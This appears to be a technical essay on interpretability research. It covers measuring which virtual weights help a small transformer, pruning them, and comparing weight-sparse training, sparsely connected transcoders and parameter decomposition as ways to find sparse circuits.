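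| δ | pⱼ | How often *j* comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.08 | −0.035 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | Never | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |

These values are in nats, the unit of the loss with natural logarithms. If the source were active on only 1% of tokens, the averages over all text would be 100 times smaller. The weight in the last row contributes the most to its logit but has by far the smallest effect.

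In the first row, the model's probability matches the true frequency, so removing the weight makes the predictions worse. A weight into a logit can be harmful only if the model's probabilities are wrong in a way that the weight makes worse. If training could adjust each of these weights separately, it would find the best value for each, because the loss has no false minima as a function of one weight into a logit. Removing a weight then couldn't lower the loss. But training can't adjust virtual weights separately, because they all go through the same 256 dimensions, so harmful weights are evidence of interference. Some of them might still be due to stopping the training early, since the researchers didn't compare the model with one that was fully trained or had a wider stream.

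Finding out whether a weight helps takes a lot of text. If all 331 million weights contributed equally to the model's improvement over uniform guessing, each would be worth about 15 billionths of a nat per token. Suppose removing a weight changes the loss by 0.01 nats on one token in 1,000, with increases and decreases almost equally common, and the average effect is 15 billionths of a nat. A 95% confidence interval would then exclude zero only after about 1.7 billion tokens. The researchers used one billion tokens for each weight in their random samples.

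### Measuring a weight into a feature

Removing a weight into a feature may turn that feature on or off. The researchers therefore compute the feature's activation with and without the weight. If *z* is the feature's input and *f* is the JumpReLU, the activation changes by

Δf = f(z) − f(z − δ)

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an inhibitory weight contributes −0.6, which lowers the feature's input to 0.2, so the feature is inactive. Without the weight, its input would be 0.8 and it would be active, so Δf is −0.8. ERA and TWERA, the scores that Ameisen and colleagues used, would miss this effect. They can also overestimate excitation. For example, if a contribution of 2 raises the input to 0.6, removing it lowers the activation by only 0.6.

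The next step is to calculate what this change does to the output. Let *v* be the vector of the feature's weights to all the logits. Removing the original weight then lowers the logits by vΔf, and the effectiveness is

½E[Δf² Var_p(v)]

where Var_p(v) is the variance of the entries of *v*, with each token weighted by its probability. The variance is zero if the feature raises all logits equally, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. If the feature in the example raises only one logit, by 1 per unit of activation, and that token has a probability of 0.2, the variance is 0.16. The inhibitory weight's effectiveness on this input is then ½ × 0.64 × 0.16, or about 0.05.

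Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness is quantitatively similar to expected attribution, but they had modified expected attribution to handle inhibition the same way effectiveness does. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the original ERA would have found the same inhibitory weights. Turner and colleagues also consider finding better features more important than refining the score.

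The effectiveness of weights that set attention is harder to measure, because changing one attention score also changes how much attention every other position gets. For these weights, the researchers hold fixed which features are active and ignore some interactions between features, so the estimates are more approximate.

### Large weights that help and large weights that harm

The researchers' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

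The largest weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful because it can only take probability away from tokens that might come next, but its effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible continuations in capital letters.

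This is strong evidence that a trained transformer can have a large weight that is only interference. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so we can't explain the weight by saying that the transcoder split the MLP layer badly, as we might if they were features.

Some other large weights are quite helpful, such as those of a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights are to the Chinese full stop and to fragments that begin the encoding of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights are to tokens such as " European", which also makes sense. Ranking the feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size changes little.

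Effectiveness doesn't always separate useful weights from harmful ones. A feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic tokens, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

For a feature that responds mainly to newlines in blocks of code, the most important weights are negative. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but attention brings in a second input from position that almost exactly cancels the first. Together, the two inputs supply at most about 30% of the input required to activate the feature, so the large positive weights don't mean that it activates at particular positions.

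The newline token has a small positive weight to the feature, but the feature is selective because other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights to it. In code, attention supplies a similar amount of input on newlines and on other whitespace. This input can be enough to activate the feature on a newline, but the negative weight usually cancels it on other whitespace. Most of these negative weights were among the feature's most effective and helpful, though someone looking only at its strongest positive inputs would miss them.

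The same could happen between MLP layers, where a route through attention might cancel a large direct weight.

To see how common such cases are, the researchers sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra weights from both ends of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. The gap was less consistent for raw weights.

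### How many weights the model can lose

The researchers next removed weights in order, from the least effective to the most effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The complete model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens. Removing 85% of the weights therefore undoes about 1.4% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead was much worse at every level in every family except negative weights from features to logits.

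But the 50 million remaining weights are still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made the model much worse.

Choosing which weights to remove by their helpfulness might work better, but calculating helpfulness for every weight would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated it for 7,765 random weights. Of these, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, about 13% had no effect, and the rest had negative averages. If the sample is representative, about 158 million weights help at least slightly. Many of the averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but weights with clearly positive averages still make up tens of percent of the sample.

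The total effect is much more concentrated. The researchers ranked the sampled weights by helpfulness and added up the positive values. The top 2.43% of the sample accounted for 90% of this sum, and the top 13.6% for 99%. In the full model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

The researchers removed one weight at a time from an otherwise complete model, and the effects of removing several weights don't necessarily add up. A model with only those 8 million weights therefore might not keep 90% of its performance. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 6, to which two weights each contribute 3, and the only alternative has a logit of 0. The loss is 0.002. Removing either weight raises it by 0.046, but removing both raises it by 0.69, more than seven times the sum of the separate effects. The sum can also be too large, as we saw with the toy models, when two weights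 cancel each other.

The sample values show how misleading the sum could be. The positive values add up to 0.000144 nats and the negative ones to 0.0000112. Scaled up to 331 million weights, that would be about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. Removing all of the harm and 1% of the help would then improve the model by about 0.4 nats. I see no reason to expect such a large improvement, and the researchers didn't test for it. The estimate depends heavily on the few largest values in the sample.

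Testing every combination isn't possible either. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account of *n* components would require interventions on all 2ⁿ subsets. A practical test would be to rank the weights in one small family by helpfulness, remove different numbers of them together, and measure the loss on text not used for the ranking.

### A better basis, or a dense computation

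Turner and colleagues conclude that a better score for each weight won't give a much sparser model. They can already remove most weights using effectiveness, and tens of percent of the weights seem to be useful. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong basis, or set of units, for describing the model's connections.

Their example is a rule that tokens ending a word make tokens starting a word more likely. If there are 1,000 tokens of each kind, writing the rule as connections between tokens takes a million weights, all of them useful. With one feature for "end of word" and another for "start of word", it takes only 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first feature, one between the two features, and 1,000 out of the second.

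Alternatively, the computation itself may be dense, so that any accurate description would need a very large number of connections. The count of 158 million helpful weights can't establish this, because all of the virtual weights come from 2.9 million parameters and so can't represent 158 million independent facts. The original matrices are already a compact description, though a hard one to understand.

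Imperfect features could also make the count too high. Olah and colleagues note that if features aren't perfectly monosemantic, some interference weights slightly reduce the loss. For example, if a "French" feature is also weakly active on Spanish text, its weights to Spanish words may help a little, although cleanly separated French and Spanish features wouldn't need them. The transcoder in this model has several polysemantic features, and the four attention heads probably each perform more than one function.

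Small helpful weights may also come from the constructive interference described in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Among twelve correlated features for the months, most of the 132 connections between different months might then be useful. A shared "month" direction could describe much of this structure more briefly, which is another reason to change the basis.

The dense alternative also has some support. The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varies by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap separating the connections that matter from the rest. Some of what a language model learns also can't be reduced to broad categories. For example, in English spelling "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does, and the model has to store many such facts whatever units we use to describe it.

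Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) provide some evidence on other bases in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into parts, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. A second network predicts which parts the model needs on each token. Training requires the model's output to stay about the same when any combination of the other parts is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

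These parts gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders did. That is encouraging, but sparsity here refers to how few parts the model needs on a single input. Different inputs may need different parts, so the total number of useful connections could still be large. Turner and colleagues also expect the virtual weights between such parts to include interference.

It is unclear how much we gain by replacing neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons. But it describes two features for "red" that combine several polysemantic neurons, so single neurons aren't always enough. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes a more optimistic estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive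 and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job. Zvi thinks the work is important but warns that others have overstated it. Even if the estimate is right, a neuron with one main job can still have thousands of useful connections.

I think a better basis would probably remove many of the helpful weights, but we don't know how many. One useful experiment would be to train the same model with a residual stream wide enough to avoid crowding. If tens of percent of its virtual weights still helped, interference couldn't be the main reason for the density. We could then compare bases by how many numbers each needs to reach the same loss. The count would have to include the numbers that define the units, because otherwise a large enough set of specialised units could make almost any computation look sparse.

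### What changes with two MLP layers

Suppose a model has two blocks and *V* is the weight from neuron *i* in the first MLP layer to neuron *j* in the second. We can use the formula for a weight into a feature, replacing the JumpReLU with the neuron's own nonlinearity. We need a transcoder only if we want to study features instead of neurons.

As before, the earlier neuron contributes

δ = aᵢV / s

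to the later neuron's input, where *s* is the normalisation scale. Removing this one connection doesn't change the stream itself, so *s* stays the same and this step is exact. For a gated neuron, we would remove the gate weight and the linear weight separately and recompute the activation each time.

The second MLP layer is the last layer, so only the final normalisation and the output matrix read what neuron *j* writes. If there is no final normalisation, removing the connection lowers the logits by vΔf, where *v* now contains the neuron's weights to the logits. The effectiveness is again ½E[Δf² Var_p(v)], and the helpfulness is

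E[log Σₖ pₖ e^(−vₖΔf) + vₜΔf]

where *t* is the token that actually came next. This is the same calculation as for one logit, except that neuron *j* can change every logit at once. It is exact, but it requires a sum over the whole vocabulary for each weight on each token where the weight has an effect.

A final normalisation complicates this, because changing neuron *j*'s output also changes the final scale. Dividing *v* by the recorded scale and ignoring the change is usually a good approximation, but it misses neurons like the one in GPT-2 medium that works almost entirely through the scale. We can instead calculate the new scale from the old stream and the change in the neuron's output, then recompute the logits exactly.

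The same reasoning applies to the last MLP layer of a deeper model, so we could measure a sample of the weights into the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small without training anything new. I would choose weights of many different sizes, as Turner and colleagues did with effectiveness, and use at least a billion tokens. The weights into the last layer may not be typical, but the experiment would directly measure which neuron-to-neuron weights help a real language model.

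For other weights, more approximations are necessary:

| Weight | What carries over | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer neuron to logit | Both formulas for one logit | Final normalisation |
| First-layer neuron to logit | Both formulas, for the direct path only | Final normalisation |
| First-layer neuron to second-layer neuron | The formula for weights into features | Normalisation before the second MLP layer and at the end |
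| Token to first-layer neuron | The change in that neuron's activation | Its effect on the output also goes through the second attention and MLP layers |

In the last case, changing a first-layer neuron at one position can affect predictions at later positions, because attention can move its output there. We could rerun everything after the neuron for each weight we remove, which would be accurate but take a lot of compute. Or we could estimate all the effects together by holding attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed and assuming that later neurons respond linearly, which would take much less compute but miss neurons that turn on or off. A weight between two MLP layers in the middle of a deep model has the same problem.

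The number of weights would also grow quickly with more layers. If we added a second layer of the same size to Turner and colleagues' model and used 4,096 features for each MLP layer, 16.8 million weights would connect the two sets of features. The second attention layer would need far more, because it could receive tokens and positions directly, through any of the four heads in the first layer, or as features of the first MLP layer. With these 29,696 possible inputs, the attention scores alone would require about 3.5 billion weights.

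With two transcoders, the error from the first also becomes an input to the second MLP layer. We could hold this error at its recorded value when we remove one weight, but after we remove many, the recorded value may be wrong because the first MLP layer would have received different inputs. Measuring neurons directly would avoid this problem.

A cross-layer transcoder would be a poor choice for this experiment. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that they can miss features in middle layers, because skipping a step reduces the number of active features. If the first MLP layer computes something and the second uses it, such a transcoder might represent both steps as one feature that writes straight to the second layer's output, leaving out the connection we wanted to measure.

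Until someone makes these measurements, we have only indirect evidence on connections in larger models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether TWERA could predict which features affect a model's answers. Two features seemed to respond to "green", but the first connected most strongly to features for colour codes and the second to features for colour names. Suppressing the second changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the first didn't change that answer, but it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

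They then made ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one in each group that affected a given answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have an effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would give 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only texts that activated the features. Adding each feature's strongest later connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. So connections ranked by use contain some information about a feature's effect on the output, but not enough to identify the right feature reliably. The test used lists of connections and suppressed whole features, so it can't show whether any single weight was helpful.

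## Training for fewer connections

Turner, Wu and Batson could remove most of a tiny model's virtual weights after training with little loss, but tens of millions remained. Another approach is to train for sparsity. Some researchers have trained language models whose weights are mostly zero. Others keep an existing model and learn which connections between its features are necessary, or split its weight matrices into parts and train the parts so that each input needs only a few of them.

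### Language models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of non-zero weights, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

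Rotating the residual stream would now turn most of the zero weights into non-zero ones, so it makes sense to ask what a single coordinate, or channel, represents.

Most neuron-to-neuron weights also become exactly zero. If each read and write vector has four non-zero entries, placed at random among 2,048 channels, an earlier neuron's write vector and a later neuron's read vector share a channel about 0.8% of the time.

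However, the remaining weights are harder to use than those in an ordinary transformer. When a layer reads from or writes to the stream, these models generally keep only the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes. An earlier neuron's output may therefore never reach the later neuron, even if the weight between them is large, though a weight of zero still rules out a direct connection.

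To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they then looked for the smallest set of neurons, attention channels, and stream reads and writes that could do it with every other component replaced by its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the non-zero weights between the components they kept.

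Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit severely harmed performance on that circuit's task.

The circuit for closing strings has nine edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One contributes to a channel that detects any quote, and both contribute to a channel that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first channel to find the opening quote and copies the second channel's value to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 edges in total, so someone could plausibly find this circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task.

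Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause errors, and it did. Very long lists also caused errors, because they diluted the average. These results support the explanation better than a plausible diagram would, because the predictions concerned inputs outside the original task. But the main steps of the circuits that the researchers explain in detail use attention, so these circuits provide little evidence about connections between two MLP layers.

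*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies individual weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, but that the same isn't true of dense models. One of the sparse models was the coding transformer from Gao and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Making a model wider without adding non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

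A sparse model is also a new model, so its circuits don't automatically explain any existing one. The researchers tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This suggests the two models represent quotes in related ways, but it doesn't show that they compute the answer through the same connections.

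### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A pruned circuit can do a task differently from the complete model. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and pruned them with a similar method. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

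The clearest test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In every sentence used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the right rule, or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. If Peter urges Leo, the right rule gives "him" and the other gives "her".

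The complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it must have been using the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a near-zero probability on same-gender sentences. They contained only the wrong rule, although they did well on the sentences used to find them.

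In another test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the method favours real behaviour to some extent, but it can still assemble a new behaviour from pieces of the model.

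If pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream, the final normalisation scales up whatever is left, so a few components can seem sufficient when the model depends on many. Holding the normalisation scales at their original values gave much larger circuits. These circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this isn't a complete solution.

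These results don't directly show that the published OpenAI circuits are wrong, because Drori replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that average replacement is an imperfect test and that their circuits fail stricter ones.

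Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method, not to sparse training. We can avoid part of the problem by studying a connection in the complete sparse model. To test a non-zero weight between two neurons, we would remove only that connection and run the model on a set of inputs that includes some for which rival explanations predict different results.

### Learning which features to connect

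To explain an existing model, we can leave its weights alone and train a sparse description of it. Drori (2025) tried this in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, with features for both the MLP and attention outputs. The method multiplies every virtual weight between features by a mask that is either 0 or 1. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the input to a later feature *j* is

zⱼ = Σᵢ Mⱼᵢ Vⱼᵢ cᵢ + bⱼ

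where cᵢ is the activation of earlier feature *i*, Vⱼᵢ is the virtual weight, and Mⱼᵢ is the mask. The mask is the same for all inputs, so two features are either always connected or never connected.

Training can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Each mask entry is therefore computed from a continuous score, which training can adjust. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the score is 0.6. The model uses a mask of 1 when it computes its output, but the gradient passes through to the score as if the mask were continuous. If several updates lower the score to 0.4, the mask becomes 0 and the connection disappears. It can come back if later updates raise the score above 0.5.

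The training loss has four parts. The first measures how well the features reconstruct the model's activations when they read its real activations. The second measures the reconstruction when each feature receives input only through its open connections. The third penalises differences between these two versions, and the fourth penalises every open connection. In the earlier example, training would remove the accidental weight of 0.1 from a Korean feature to a recipes feature if doing so increased the other losses by less than the penalty. It would keep a large inhibitory weight if removing it turned on the wrong features, although ERA and TWERA might score that weight zero.

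Drori tested the method on the smallest Pythia model, with 4,096 features in each dictionary. Allowing more connections lowered the reconstruction error, but the error stayed high even with all connections open. The features don't capture the activations perfectly, and each layer's errors carry over to the next. Many features also never activated, which Drori attributes mostly to a basic training problem unrelated to the masks.

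Some connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies had inputs from similar features, which had inputs from features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Other connections didn't make sense, such as a strong one from a feature for text after words like "digital" and "visual" to a feature for text after the letter "y".

A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 inputs, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. One general "of" feature might have replaced most of them. Drori doubted that the results gave much more insight than reading the largest weights between ordinary features, but didn't compare the two.

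The masks also take a lot of memory, because every pair of features needs one. Drori suggests keeping about 1,000 candidates for each feature, chosen by how often features are active together. This would probably exclude the strongest inhibitory connections, for the same reason that ERA and TWERA miss them.

For connections between MLP layers, training the same masks on an ordinary transcoder for each layer would be safer, because cross-layer features can skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit.

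The learned connections may be unfaithful even when reconstruction is good, so we should test them by changing an earlier feature in the original model and checking whether later features respond as the masked weights predict. The test should include pairs of features whose connection is closed, where the direct effect should be negligible. Holding the components in between at their recorded values would exclude indirect effects.

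Researchers had already tried learning sparse connections within a single MLP layer. In a 2023 experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, Riggs and colleagues fitted sparse linear connections from features of a layer's input to features of its output. A later method by Farnik and colleagues trains both sets of features together and penalises the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. Drori points out that this method allows connections to differ between tokens, whereas a mask is the same for every token. Both methods describe what one layer does across its nonlinearity, so they can complement a virtual weight between layers but can't replace it.

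### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of its activations. Attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition both look for components that add up to the original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. The attribution-based version uses gradients to estimate which components an input needs. The stochastic version trains a function to predict this, and tests the prediction by removing random amounts of the components it predicts are unnecessary.

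The stochastic version writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the dot product of its input with a direction *v* and writes the result along another direction *u*. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent computations in superposition. Another term contains whatever the parts do not reproduce.

For every part and token position, the trained function gives an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by a number chosen between *g* and 1. A part with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. The output should stay about the same whichever numbers the method chooses.

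This test is much stricter than removing all unimportant parts at once, which could discard two parts that cancel each other, like the pair of weights in the toy-model example. To pass the test, the function must mark both parts as important. This requirement also guards against the kind of circuit that Drori found.

Random choices may rarely find the most damaging combination, so in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire added an adversary that searches for it. They also added a penalty that favors splitting parts that are important on many tokens.

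In a four-layer model, the 24 attention and MLP matrices were divided into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, 205 parts were needed at each token position. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available parts hardly changed the number in use, whereas transcoders kept adding features as they were made larger. This is a substantial advantage for counting connections, because the count should depend less on the size we choose.

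The decomposition still loses a lot of the model's ability. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss rises to 2.84 with random strengths for the less important parts, and to 2.94 with only the parts whose importance is above zero. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also lost its advantage over transcoders in balancing sparsity and accuracy when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives, although it performed better on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

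The adversary could also break it. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, compared with 67 for setting all the weight matrices to zero. But no decomposition should have to withstand every possible adversary. Suppose 1,000 unimportant parts each contribute a random amount of interference, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Their sum is typically about 1.1 in size, because most of the interference cancels. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves a total of about 14, so it can do damage even if the decomposition has correctly identified the important parts.

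One of their examples shows how the choice of test affects the connections found between MLP layers. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the parts responsible, first using an adversary and then removing everything they didn't select. The second method needed only six parts and raised the probability to 0.895. But when an adversary controlled the strengths of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005, so the six parts did not fully account for the computation.

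With the adversary, the search kept 150 parts. Several in the first MLP layer respond to verbs and feed a verb detector in the third MLP layer, which helps predict a pronoun. In the six-part version, the detector gets its input directly from the embedding of "lost", and these connections between MLP layers are missing. Simple pruning can therefore remove the kind of connection we are looking for. Even the larger set isn't complete, since the adversary could still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. Its connections are also estimated from gradients on one prompt, and the researchers didn't test each one.

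### Interference between the parts

We can use these parts to split the neuron-to-neuron weights between two MLP layers. Let the earlier layer's output matrix be a sum of parts *pₐqₐᵀ*, where *qₐ* reads the neurons' activations and *pₐ* is the direction written to the residual stream. Let the later layer's input matrix be a sum of parts *s_b t_bᵀ*, where *t_b* reads the stream and *s_b* sends the result to the neurons. If we leave out the small remaining terms, the product is

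W_in W_out = Σ_b Σₐ (t_b · pₐ) s_b qₐᵀ

The virtual weight between two parts is t_b · pₐ. Its value can be accidental even if every part is a real mechanism of the model, because the parts' directions share the residual stream. The model in the Goodfire experiment uses about 10,000 parts, but its stream has only 768 dimensions.

For example, one part might write the earlier "Korean" direction and another might read the "recipes" direction. Both parts could be essential on suitable text, and their product would still contain the accidental connection of 0.1. Nothing in the training objective removes it. The method can weaken either part, but that changes all of the part's connections together, so it never tests this connection separately.

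Importance values help somewhat because they let us ignore the connection on texts that don't need both parts, but a Korean recipe may need both. Strong activation is an even weaker guide. Braun and colleagues found an attention part that responds strongly to most forms of "to be", but the model usually needs it after "it" or "there" and not after "she" or "they".

To test whether a connection between two parts matters, we would have to remove its term from the later part's input and measure the effect. We could also train masks on the products of parts, as Drori did for transcoder features. This might combine the more stable units of parameter decomposition with an explicit choice of connections, although it would need a mask for each pair.

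### Choosing a method

Weight-sparse training is the best option for anyone who wants a small model with readable circuits, perhaps to study how transformers solve simple tasks or to test other interpretability methods. It is a poor choice for explaining a model already in use, unless the bridges become much more reliable.

Sparsely connected transcoders are worth trying on a small existing model if we already have good features and want one list of connections, including inhibitory ones, that applies to all inputs. They are still a prototype, and we should first check whether the masks do better than simply ranking connections by weight or by use.

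Parameter decomposition is well suited to explaining an existing model in terms of its own weights, particularly if attention is involved or the aim is to edit the model. Braun and colleagues used the parts they found to change how their model predicts emoticons. The method has the most demanding faithfulness test of the three, but the largest model it has been applied to in the published work covered here has 67 million parameters. For a single behaviour in a much larger model, it is more practical to shortlist connections with TWERA or an attribution graph and then ablate them one at a time.
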